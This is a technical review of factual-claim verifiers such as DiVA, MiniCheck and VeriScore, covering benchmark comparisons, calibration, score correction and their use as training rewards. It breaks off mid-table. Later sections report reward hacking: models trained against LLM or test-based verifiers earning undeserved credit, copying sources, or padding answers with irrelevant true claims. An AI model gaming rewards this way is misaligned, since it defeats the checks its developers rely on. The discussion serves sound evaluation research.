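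The Vivaldi question is better evidence that the scorer makes its own comparison. The notes on the three answers are nearly identical as printed. They name the Rialto as the famous bridge but contain no verdict on the answers, yet the scorer put "Ponte di Rialto" 0.23 above the Ponte Vecchio. Removing the reasoning and scoring all the benchmark answers from the facts alone would show how often the scorer can make this comparison.

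DiVA may have one advantage over MiniCheck and HHEM when its evidence is wrong. Those models learn whether a document supports a claim, so a good one should reject "Paris" when the document wrongly names Berlin. DiVA instead trains on pairs of answers ranked against a reference answer. If the notes on some training questions were mistaken, the loss still rewarded the scorer for preferring the right answer, so it could have learned to rely partly on its own memory. Nobody has tested whether it did, for example by putting false facts in the notes. Relying on memory would help only when the model's memory is more accurate than its evidence, as the experiments with swapped references showed for LLM judges.

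### Why a ranking score is not a probability

DiVA scored the Rialto, the best answer to the bridge question, at 0.4448 and Pluto, the second-best answer to the underworld question, at 0.4580. No single threshold can therefore accept the Rialto and reject Pluto. A threshold of 0.45 rejects the incorrect answer "Venice" but also rejects the Rialto, which is correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.44 accepts the Rialto but still accepts Pluto.

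That example is less damaging than it looks, because Pluto is a defensible answer. With a threshold of 0.4, DiVA would reasonably accept Dis Pater, Pluto and the Rialto and reject the other three answers. But two questions aren't enough to show that 0.4 works in general, and DiVA's training doesn't guarantee that any threshold will.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question. If DiVA had scored every answer to the underworld question 0.1 lower, at 0.4409, 0.3580 and 0.1188, the gaps would be the same, and so would the loss and the ranking. But Pluto would now score well below the Rialto, and a threshold of 0.4 would reject it.

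*Poolwise* (2026), a study of how to evaluate reward models, which score responses for training and selection, gives the general form. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels c(x), so comparisons within a prompt don't change, even if c(x) is 0.1 for one prompt and 50 for the next. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual choice for reward models, but c(x) also cancels in DiVA's margin loss.

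With the Bradley–Terry loss, one can at least turn a difference into a probability. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the model assumes that the chance of people preferring response y_w to response y_l is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73 that the first response is better than the second, and so do scores of 102 and 101. In either case, both responses may be false. DiVA's margin loss doesn't assume this relationship between score gaps and probabilities, so its gaps can't be interpreted this way.

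In practice, scores for different questions may still be roughly comparable. The same weights score every question, and a model that has learned to lower the score when the notes contradict an answer may do so by similar amounts each time. Training doesn't require the scores to be comparable, though, so a developer has to measure whether they are.

The usual remedy is the one recommended in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. A developer could collect answers known to be right or wrong and fit a curve of the share that are right at each score. This would correct a scale that is too high or too low everywhere, but not one that shifts between questions. Any curve that rises with the score keeps Pluto above the Rialto. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), which studies how to search for correct answers when checking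 them is expensive, avoids the problem in its theory by defining a separate curve for each prompt x:

h_x(r) = P(correct | score r, prompt x)

Fitting such a curve requires known correct and incorrect answers to the question being checked, and someone who already had those would have little need for the verifier.

Training on absolute labels deals with the problem more directly. If the model must predict 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, adding 0.1 to every score for a question changes the loss. *Poolwise* shows the same for a loss that compares scores with human ratings. That loss pulls the average score for each prompt towards the average rating. MiniCheck and the grounding probes learn from absolute labels. The probes' expected calibration error was 0.073 to 0.088 on the full RAGTruth test set, but reached 0.121 on individual task types. Absolute labels therefore help, though they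 don't make the scores dependable everywhere.

DiVA could have done something similar, since its LLM judge labelled each answer before the pairs were formed. It uses rankings because absolute grades are hard to define for partly correct answers. The existing labels might be good enough for the narrower question of whether an answer is correct, and a second output trained on them could supply the missing probability.

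This problem doesn't affect a developer who only wants the best of several answers to one question, because shifting all their scores by the same amount doesn't change which one is highest. But the scores can't be relied on to decide whether an answer is good enough to show, since one answer will score highest even if all of them are false. The same problem arises when a verifier splits a long text, such as a biography, into atomic claims and averages their scores, because training on pairs doesn't make scores for different claims comparable.

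### A number without a reason

A score such as 0.4580 comes with no reasoning that a person who disagrees could dispute. *MiniCheck* lists among its limitations that its models don't reveal how they reach a decision, which makes it hard to trace an error to a particular part of the claim or document. One workaround is to split the claim and score each atomic fact separately. A low score then identifies the problematic fact but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Splitting also takes more computation, and it lowered the average balanced accuracy of the largest MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3%.

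DiVA is easier to inspect because it keeps the log and the notes. A reader of the bridge example can check that Vivaldi was born in Venice and that the city's famous bridge is the Rialto. But the notes are only the scorer's input, so they don't explain why "Venice" got 0.3479 rather than 0.1, or whether the scorer used the facts, the reasoning or the style of the answer. A reader can see when a generative verifier's reasons contradict its verdict, as they did for the Roman gods, but can't tell from DiVA's score whether the scorer ignored the notes.

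For this reason, some newer verifiers no longer return just a single number. *SEVA* argues that with only a label, operators can't audit a decision and AI agents can't correct their mistakes. Its verifier matches parts of a claim to the evidence, writes out its reasoning, names the type of error and gives a calibrated confidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by having separate agents produce a certificate. One part of the system lists the claims in a piece of work and how they depend on one another, without access to the verdict. Another independently works out what the task requires, and the system uses both to derive conditions that can be checked one by one. The published tests cover computer tasks, mathematics and cybersecurity, where a program can often run such a check, but checking a claim about a composer's birthplace would still require a search.

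## How the four families compare on the same questions

Huang and colleagues tested all four families on the same questions with the same two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. That makes their results easier to interpret than numbers from separate papers, which differ in models, claims and search tools.

### The questions and the ranked answers

FGVeriBench takes its 1,679 questions from six existing datasets. The general questions mostly need one fact and come from Natural Questions (203 questions), TriviaQA (372) and PopQA (365). The multi-hop questions, like the one about Vivaldi's birthplace, need several facts in sequence and come from HotpotQA (287), MuSiQue (154) and 2WikiMultihopQA (298).

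Huang and colleagues kept only questions with a single unambiguous answer. Several language models answered each question, and a commercial model sorted the answers into correct, intermediate and incorrect. The researchers then drew one answer of each kind at random. Three graduate students checked the result and agreed with one another only 64.8% of the time, even though they saw an order proposed by software.

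### Results with the 7B model

Each figure is the plain average over three datasets, with Kendall's tau multiplied by 100:

| Verifier | General: Precision@1 | General: tau | Multi-hop: Precision@1 | Multi-hop: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 33.33 | 0 | 33.33 | 0 |
| Naive generative | 70.96 | 60.78 | 56.43 | 38.34 |
| Naive discriminative | 72.24 | 60.41 | 62.48 | 43.34 |
| Agentic generative | 79.95 | 74.14 | 65.68 | 54.33 |
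| Generative scorer, with search | 79.89 | 73.91 | 71.58 | 54.58 |
| DiVA (agentic discriminative) | 88.41 | 85.55 | 79.89 | 74.61 |

DiVA scores highest in every column. On general questions, it put about 93% of answer pairs in the right order, compared with 87% for the agentic generative verifier and 80% for the naive ones. With the 4B model, it also had the highest average Precision@1, at 88% on general questions and 84% on multi-hop questions.

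Neither naive family has a consistent advantage. On general questions with the 7B model, the 1.3-point gap in Precision@1 is about 12 questions out of 940, which could easily be chance. With the 4B model, the written verdict had the better tau on both kinds of question, but the trained score had the better Precision@1 on multi-hop questions.

The generative scorer's 7B and 4B models have identical figures for TriviaQA and PopQA, with all four numbers matching to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so at least one model's average for general questions is unreliable. On Natural Questions, where the two models' figures differ, the 4B scorer put the best answer first on two more of the 203 questions than DiVA did.

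### Separating search from the trained score

The four families form a two-by-two design, so one can change the source of knowledge while keeping the output the same, or the reverse. These are the resulting changes in tau for the 7B model:

| Change | General | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Add search to a written verdict | +13.4 | +16.0 |
| Add search to a trained score | +25.1 | +31.3 |
| Swap a written verdict for a trained score, without search | −0.4 | +5.0 |
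| Swap a written verdict for a trained score, with search | +11.4 | +20.3 |

Search helps whatever form the verifier's output takes. The trained score helps only a little without search, but a lot with it. That makes sense if the scoring layer mainly learns to compare an answer with evidence, because without evidence it can only learn what true answers tend to look like.

However, the last row overstates how much the scoring layer contributes, because DiVA condenses its search log into short notes before scoring, while the agentic generative verifier judges from the full log. When DiVA's scorer also reads the full log, its lead with the 7B model falls from 11.4 points to 4.9 on general questions and from 20.3 to 3.7 on multi-hop ones. In that setup, the prompted generative scorer beats it on multi-hop Precision@1, 71.6% to 67.8%. With the 4B model, DiVA keeps more of its lead (6.8 points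 on general questions and 12.4 on multi-hop ones).

Those smaller leads may understate the real gap, because truncation may have cut evidence from the full logs. The obvious missing test is to run an agentic generative verifier on the condensed notes.

The two generative verifiers rank all three answers together, while DiVA and the generative scorer rate each answer separately. This difference probably matters little, at least for the 7B model, because the generative scorer and the agentic generative verifier have almost the same tau.

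### Yes-or-no verdicts and long texts

Huang and colleagues also relabelled some of the answers as simply correct or incorrect, and separately had the verifiers rank long texts. The long texts come from the FActScore dataset, which has three AI-written biographies of each person. Each verifier checks a biography's atomic claims one at a time, and the results determine the order of the three. All figures are percentages except tau:

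| Verifier | Model | TriviaQA accuracy | HotpotQA accuracy | Long texts: Precision@1 | Long texts: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | GPT-4 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Naive generative | 7B | 66.1 | 43.5 | 33.1 | 5.8 |
| Agentic generative | 7B | 76.0 | 50.2 | 46.3 | 25.8 |
| DiVA | 7B | 88.6 | 71.0 | 59.8 | 38.4 |
| Naive generative | 4B | 66.4 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 9.5 |
| Agentic generative | 4B | 74.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 41.4 |
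| DiVA | 4B | 88.2 | 72.9 | 65.4 | 47.6 |

DiVA's lead on the short answers is large, but the test may favour it. The researchers describe the task as giving correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. Guessing would succeed half the time, so the naive generative verifier's 43.5% on HotpotQA suggests that giving both answers the same verdict counted as a failure. A verifier that returns decimals almost never gives two answers the same score.

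On long texts, FActScore with GPT-4 beats the 7B version of DiVA on both measures, and only the 4B version of DiVA beats FActScore. The 4B agentic generative verifier also slightly outperforms the 7B DiVA, so the choice of model mattered more here than the scoring layer. All of these small gaps could be noise, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of about 160 questions, which gives each Precision@1 near 60% a margin of error of seven or eight points.

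The task also requires pooling scores for different claims, which DiVA's training doesn't make comparable.

### Trained and prompted rivals

DiVA's scorer was trained on questions from the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the benchmark's six sources. With the 7B model, DiVA beats the agentic generative verifier by an average of 14.1 points of tau on those two datasets and 16.7 on the other four. Because the lead is smaller on the two familiar datasets, familiarity probably doesn't explain it.

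Familiarity with the labels is harder to rule out. An LLM judge labelled DiVA's training answers, and an LLM judge also did the first sorting of the benchmark's answers, so DiVA could learn how such a judge treats vague answers, wordy answers and refusals. The generative verifiers had to infer this from an instruction to rank answers by factual correctness.

Putting a few examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap with little extra work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 12 LLMs whether a document supports a statement, first with instructions alone and then with nine worked examples. The examples helped all but one model. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, rose from 78.1 to 84.8 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 85.4 to 88.7 for OpenAI's o1.

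Training the generative verifier would make the test fairer still. Zheng and colleagues did this with the same Qwen2.5-7B model, though on different questions. They trained it to imitate 1,447 demonstrations of searching and judging, which Claude Opus 4.8 produced with access to the correct labels. On claims from long answers, the model's macro-F1 rose from 43.6 with neither training nor search to 71.8 with both, and the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 96.7% to 38.5%. On a second benchmark, unlike its training data, macro-F1 rose from 48.6 to 66.0. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of search, but it suggests that results from a prompted 7B model understate what generative verifiers can do.

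Larger models also need search less, at least for well-covered facts. On Zheng and colleagues' second benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2 from memory, ahead of all five older systems that search (60.9 to 69.3). On the first benchmark, it scored about the same as FActScore (65.1 against 64.8) and still accepted 69% of the unsupported claims. The benefit of search in FGVeriBench would therefore probably shrink with a frontier model. It is less clear whether DiVA's advantage over written verdicts would shrink too. Huang and colleagues found that DiVA with a small scorer still beat an agentic generative verifier with 14 billion parameters, but they didn't test a larger one.

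### What the middle answer measures

The paper's examples give some reason to doubt that a good ranking shows a verifier can tell a slight error from a serious one. For the question about Alice Delamar's father, the middle answer is a refusal rather than a slight error.

Another question is which actor in *The King's Speech* played the person who was King of England in 1950. The top and middle answers both correctly name Colin Firth, but the middle one is longer and discusses the years involved. The bottom answer is "George VI", who was king in 1950 but was not the actor. None of the three contains a false statement about the film or the king, but they differ in how directly they answer the question.

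Huang and colleagues print five questions with ranked answers. The middle-ranked answers are a refusal, a correct but wordy answer, the name of a city instead of its bridge, a god's name already given in the question, and James Monroe. Only Monroe is a near miss in the usual sense of a specific answer that is wrong but close. Five examples can't show how common each type is, but if they are typical, tau partly measures whether a verifier ranks refusals and wordy answers the way the benchmark does, which gives an advantage to verifiers trained on similar labels.

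The benchmark is also a limited test of claims at the edge of a model's knowledge, because its questions are several years old and many of the answers are widely available. Search may matter more for obscure subjects. Adding it to the 7B model's written verdict raised tau by 8.9 points on Natural Questions, 13.4 on TriviaQA and 17.8 on PopQA, which covers many little-known subjects. The trained score gained about 25 points on all three.

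A more direct test would be to ask the model every question before showing it the candidate answers, then report results separately for the questions it can and can't answer. The published averages combine the two groups, so a verifier could score well overall while guessing on the questions its model can't answer.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A verifier can disagree with a benchmark because the benchmark's label is wrong or the example is ambiguous. Seo and colleagues checked for this in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. Four LLMs judged each example. Whenever at least one disagreed with the human label, three LLM judges assessed its reasoning, and the 344 examples that passed went to human inspectors. The original label was wrong in 117 of these, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the LLM was clearly mistaken in the other 68.

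In one ambiguous example, the statement and the document used different nicknames for the football club Manchester United, "Red Devils" and "United". Whether the document supports the statement depends on whether the reader may use outside knowledge that both names refer to the same club. *DeepFact* similarly sorts its verifier's disagreements with three older datasets, separating likely model errors from unclear claims and labels that don't fit the evidence.

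Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the examples in their whole collection had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. They warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of verifiers. MiniCheck's 7B model, which returns only a label, fell from second to fifth of nine. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The procedure may favour LLMs over MiniCheck, though, because it re-examined only labels that at least one of four LLMs had disputed. A wrong label that all four agreed with stayed wrong. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but other LLMs probably make many of the same judgements.

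Random labelling errors can't explain a lead like DiVA's, because they make verifiers look more alike. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a verifier with true accuracy a appears to have accuracy

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The measured gap between two verifiers is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 6.7% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.7. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a verifier can learn them. If LLM judges tend to mislabel the same kind of answer in both DiVA's training data and the benchmark, DiVA gets credit for reproducing the mistake.

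### Verdicts and scores in other domains

Evidence from tasks other than factual questions doesn't consistently favour scoring layers. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied autoformalization, the translation of a problem from ordinary language into formal logic that a program can solve. A mistranslation, such as "less than" instead of "greater than", can leave the solver's answer unchanged, so checking that answer can miss the error.

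Verifiers trained on the same kind of labels to detect unfaithful translations performed differently depending on their form of output. The probability of the word "Yes" reached an AUROC of 0.983, and a trained two-class layer reached 0.921. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, the first method would therefore rank them wrongly about 2% of the time and the second about 8%. Starting the layer from already trained weights made almost no difference, so its random starting point probably doesn't explain the gap. The word "Yes" doesn't seem to be essential either, since neutral letters such as "A" and "B" also worked.

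This is evidence against adding a scoring layer, but not against using scores, because the probability of "Yes" is itself a fine-grained score. Huang and colleagues could have shown whether DiVA needs its extra layer by taking the same kind of score from their generative model after it had read the notes.

When a verifier checks claims against documents, writing out its reasons seems to help the reader more than it improves accuracy. Seo and colleagues trained a verifier, ClearCheck, that can either answer directly or reason first, and the two modes gave similar results.

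*SEVA* shows how an explanation can help a reader. Given a source stating that 60% of subjects showed improvement and a claim that 60% "significantly improved", its 3B model flags "significantly" as unsupported and suggests removing it. On Seo and colleagues' corrected examples, however, it scored 69.0, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck's 7B model. The gap may be due to SEVA's smaller model and smaller training set (about 5,000 examples, compared with MiniCheck's 35,000) rather than to its explanations.

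A detailed explanation can also look more reliable than it is. *SEVA* reports a quality score of 0.997 out of 1 for its matches between claim and source. But any match scores 1 if it has a valid label and passages of reasonable length, even if the source passage is irrelevant to the claim.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* compared certificates with scores on tasks that AI agents carry out in a terminal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged 36 groups of five attempts, and every group contained both successes and failures. Choosing by certificate gave a successful attempt in 30 groups, while choosing by Kwok and colleagues' scoring method gave one in 24. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decided many of the choices made by score.

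That test favoured the certificates in two ways. The certificate system ran programs in the finished workspace, while the scoring method only read a record of what the agent had done. The difference could therefore come from better evidence instead of a better form of output, much as search accounts for part of DiVA's lead. Certificates also have only a few levels, which makes ties more likely, and a group counted as a success if any of its top-ranked attempts was correct.

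Still, a certificate gives others a check they can rerun, which a score does not. In one task, an agent had to write fast code to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The benchmark passed the code, but the verifier tested 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the code's output failed the task's own condition. Rerunning that check confirms that the benchmark was wrong.

### Comparing at equal cost

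When no search is needed, discriminative verifiers are much faster than generative ones. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on competition mathematics in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Their discriminative verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, checked 32 solutions to a problem in 1.66 seconds. A generative verifier with 32 billion parameters took 3,424 seconds to check each solution twice, more than double the time needed to write the solutions. The gap comes from the generative verifier's larger size and the long reasoning it writes.

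A verifier that uses little compute leaves more for generating solutions. With less than about 22 minutes per problem, the scorer combined with a majority vote beat the generative verifier by as much as 15.3 points. With more time, the generative verifier did better. The vote was essential because the scores alone picked the right answer less often than a majority vote alone did (60.8% against 66.6%).

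The same saving applies to a probe that checks a factual claim from memory, but much less to DiVA. After the same kind of search, DiVA writes separate notes on each of the three answers, while the agentic generative verifier writes one explanation and one ranking. DiVA therefore probably generates more text per question than the generative verifier it outperforms. A comparison at equal compute would let the generative verifier generate more text, for instance by writing several rankings and averaging them.

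## What verifier errors do to benchmark scores, answer selection and training

When a verifier grades a benchmark, its errors change the score by an amount that depends on how good the graded model is. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, A the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is then

m = Ap + F(1 − p)

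On old basketball scores, GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of correct answers (A) and 12% of wrong ones (F). At those rates, a model that is right half the time scores 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 46%, which is 4 points too low. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 73.2%, 16.8 points too low. A model that is right less than 37.5% of the time scores too high, and one that is never right still scores 12%.

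If the verifier has the same error rates on both models, it keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap between their scores. The formula multiplies the true gap by A − F, which statisticians call Youden's index, J. Here J is 0.68, so the true gap of 40 points becomes 27.2.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p recovers the true rate:

p = (m − F)/(A − F)

A reported score of 46% corrects to (0.46 − 0.12)/0.68, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates A and F from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose true labels are known.

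The correction fails if the verifier's error rates on that sample differ from its rates on the benchmark, as they will if one has more obscure facts than the other. On share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers combined, GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of true statements and 36% of false ones, so a model that is right half the time would score 59%. Correcting this score with the rates from the 2013 basketball games would give (0.59 − 0.12)/0.68, or 69%, which increases the overestimate from 9 points to 19.

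Using the same questions for calibration doesn't fully solve this. Models tend to make mistakes on obscure facts, which verifiers also judge least accurately, so F depends on which questions a model gets wrong. Two models with the same true score can therefore need different corrections. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one set of error rates between models for this reason. The resulting error grows as 1/J, so it is largest with a weak verifier. Labeling a sample of each model's answers by hand is safer.

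Verifiers that search have uneven error rates too. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims from a text and checks each against web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Biographies written by an untrained Llama model contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore accepted 12. If the audit's percentages hold for those biographies, the evidence supported about 17.

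The choice of evidence mattered even more. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision (the share of supported claims) fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote full answers, and the models' ranking changed.

### Picking one answer from sixteen

A developer can also use a verifier to choose among several answers. Take sixteen answers, one of them correct, and a verifier with the same rates of 80% and 12%. If its errors are independent and the developer picks at random among the answers it accepts, the chance of picking the correct one is

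A × (1 − (1 − F)¹⁶)/(16F) = 0.8 × 0.453 ≈ 36%

A random pick would succeed 6% of the time, and using the verifier raises that to 36%. The developer still ends up with a wrong answer about 61% of the time, because the verifier has a 12% chance of accepting each of the fifteen wrong answers and so accepts 1.8 of them on average. In the other 3% of cases, it accepts nothing. Halving F to 6% would raise the success rate to 52%, while accepting every correct answer with F still at 12% would raise it to only 45%.

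Generating more answers helps only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate when each of N answers is independently correct with probability p:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = Ap and s = Ap + F(1 − p)

The ratio a/s is the precision of the verifier's acceptances. As N grows, S approaches this ratio but never exceeds it. If one answer in sixteen is correct on average, S cannot exceed about 31%, even with a thousand answers. This limit is lower than 36% because the number of correct answers now varies, and some sets of sixteen contain none.

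Errors aren't independent in practice, and the effect depends on what they have in common. If all fifteen wrong answers made the same mistake, the verifier would presumably accept all of them or none, and the correct answer would win about 71% of the time. But shared errors make extra checks less useful. A majority vote of three independent checks would cut F from 12% to about 4%, while three checks that always agree would leave it unchanged. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Adding judges lowers the precision ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

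Factual errors also overlap between models. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on share prices, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

### DiVA's results with sixteen answers

DiVA gives every answer a score, so it can take the highest instead of picking at random among those it accepts. Huang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions: Natural Questions, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions. The results are token-level F1 scores, which measure how many words the chosen answer shares with the reference:

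| Answers written by | Chosen by | Natural Questions | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | no verifier | 23.82 | 11.14 | 15.02 |
| | FActScore with GPT-4 | 25.81 | 10.44 | 19.05 |
| | DiVA, 7B | 24.38 | 14.60 | 23.40 |
| | DiVA, 4B | 26.14 | 14.28 | 21.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no verifier | 19.22 | 9.81 | 13.72 |
| | FActScore with GPT-4 | 19.72 | 11.36 | 13.42 |
| | DiVA, 7B | 22.23 | 11.78 | 17.58 |
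| | DiVA, 4B | 22.15 | 11.61 | 19.01 |

DiVA improves on the unaided model in every case, by up to 8.4 points on Bamboogle. But the 7B version gains only 0.6 points on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, where FActScore does better. The gains on MuSiQue with Llama-3.1-8B are about two points.

Some of these changes may have little to do with truth, because token-level F1 penalises extra words. If the reference is "James Madison", the answer "James Madison was president in 1812" is correct but scores only 0.5. A verifier could therefore raise the average just by picking short answers. The paper also doesn't report how often at least one of the sixteen answers was right, so it is unclear whether DiVA missed good answers or had none to choose from. The test also omits an agentic generative verifier, which would have been the most informative comparison.

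### Training on a verifier's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A verifier that occasionally accepts a wrong answer changes a benchmark score by a point or two, but in training it rewards the model for that answer, and the model produces more like it.

Verifier errors do limited harm to training if they depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that correct answers then receive an average reward of A and wrong ones receive F, so the useful signal is the difference, J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows training when J is positive, and that no amount of computing power helps when J is zero or negative. At equal J, false acceptances often did more damage than false rejections.

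Real errors follow patterns, though. A verifier might have F = 12% because it always accepts one type of wrong answer, which makes up 12% of wrong answers, and never accepts the others. That type always earns 1, while a correct answer earns 0.8 on average. Although J starts at 0.68, training favours the mistake, and F rises as the mistake becomes more common. A verifier that relied on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia would make this error on questions about Germany's current chancellor, always rewarding "Angela Merkel".

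Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a checklist of criteria, and used an LLM verifier to decide which criteria an answer met. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger judges recheck the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o mini as the medical verifier, all three judges rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. Before training, GPT-4o mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

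A better verifier didn't fix gaps in the checklists. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model, but judges who compared answers without the checklists preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct.

Drift of this kind isn't inevitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty code through. The share of false acceptances didn't grow in any of them, as theory predicts when J is positive. But in one run that looked harmless on average, close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated in certain tasks.

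### Why good selection doesn't make a good reward

A verifier that reliably picks the best answer can still work poorly as a training reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers for coding agents. Using them to select answers raised the share of solved tasks by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as a reward, the first produced steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

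Selection depends only on which answer scores highest, but training uses every score. If a verifier gives two correct answers 0.9 and 0.2 and two wrong answers 0.3 each, selection succeeds because the top answer is correct. Training compares each score with the average, 0.425, so it discourages the correct answer that scored 0.2 more than either wrong answer.

The first verifier had an AUROC 0.095 higher than the second and about a third of its calibration error. In a later experiment, a model trained on a poorly calibrated reward solved 15% of the tasks in Terminal Bench, compared with 30% to 32.5% for models trained on better rewards. The poorly calibrated reward also had a lower AUROC, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from poor calibration.

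Huang and colleagues leave training with DiVA to future work. The lack of a common scale across questions might matter less in training, which compares each score with the average for the same question. But when every answer is false, training would still reinforce the one that DiVA ranks first. A verifier that rejected them all would be safer, because the model would learn nothing from them. Perhaps DiVA's ranking should count toward the reward only when such a verifier accepts at least one answer.

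### Rewards that search

For long answers, researchers have begun to use search-based verifiers as rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sped up VeriScore from two minutes per response to under five seconds so that it could score answers during training. If VeriScore finds T claims in an answer and evidence for S of them, the reward is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ·1[better than the reference answer]

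The first term is roughly precision. The second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. (Malformed responses get −1.) The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights λ and μ. These are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
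|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward with the best factuality figures produced the answers that GPT-4o preferred least. In an early run, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore correctly counted each claim as true, but the reward didn't depend on whether the response answered the question. The relevance bonus largely fixed this.

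Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for evaluation too, though with different underlying models, and had no human check. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains, along with those of four other methods. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They could run only a tenth of the original training and updated only a small part of the model, so this doesn't refute the original result. They also confirmed that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote full answers, so there was no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit this flaw in the short run.

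VeriScore also labels true claims without retrieved support the same as false ones, so a model trained on it may learn to leave out true facts about obscure subjects. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes an alternative that checks only whether the response contradicts the retrieved documents. This avoids penalizing obscure truths, but presumably also misses inventions too obscure for any document to contradict. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models exploit rewards for faithfulness to a source by copying the source, and that common defences only shift the problem.

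Verifier errors can also make a model abstain too often when training rewards abstention. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. With perfect grading, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 67% likely to be right. With a verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones, that threshold rises to about 80%, so the model would learn to decline many questions it would probably answer correctly. Even with reference answers for grading, several of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs ended with the model declining nearly every question.

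### Deciding when to search

Searching for evidence on every claim is expensive, so a developer might build a cascade, in which a cheaper verifier scores each claim from memory and only the uncertain ones get a search. The search can't correct the first verifier's confident mistakes. If that verifier accepts 12 of 100 false claims and is confident about 8 of them, the cascade accepts those 8 however good the search is.

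*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a similar cascade on 495 claims. The first stage was Jev, a cheap verifier that returns a verdict and a probability without writing text. Both stages received the evidence, so the second was a stronger, more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of a search.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
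|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
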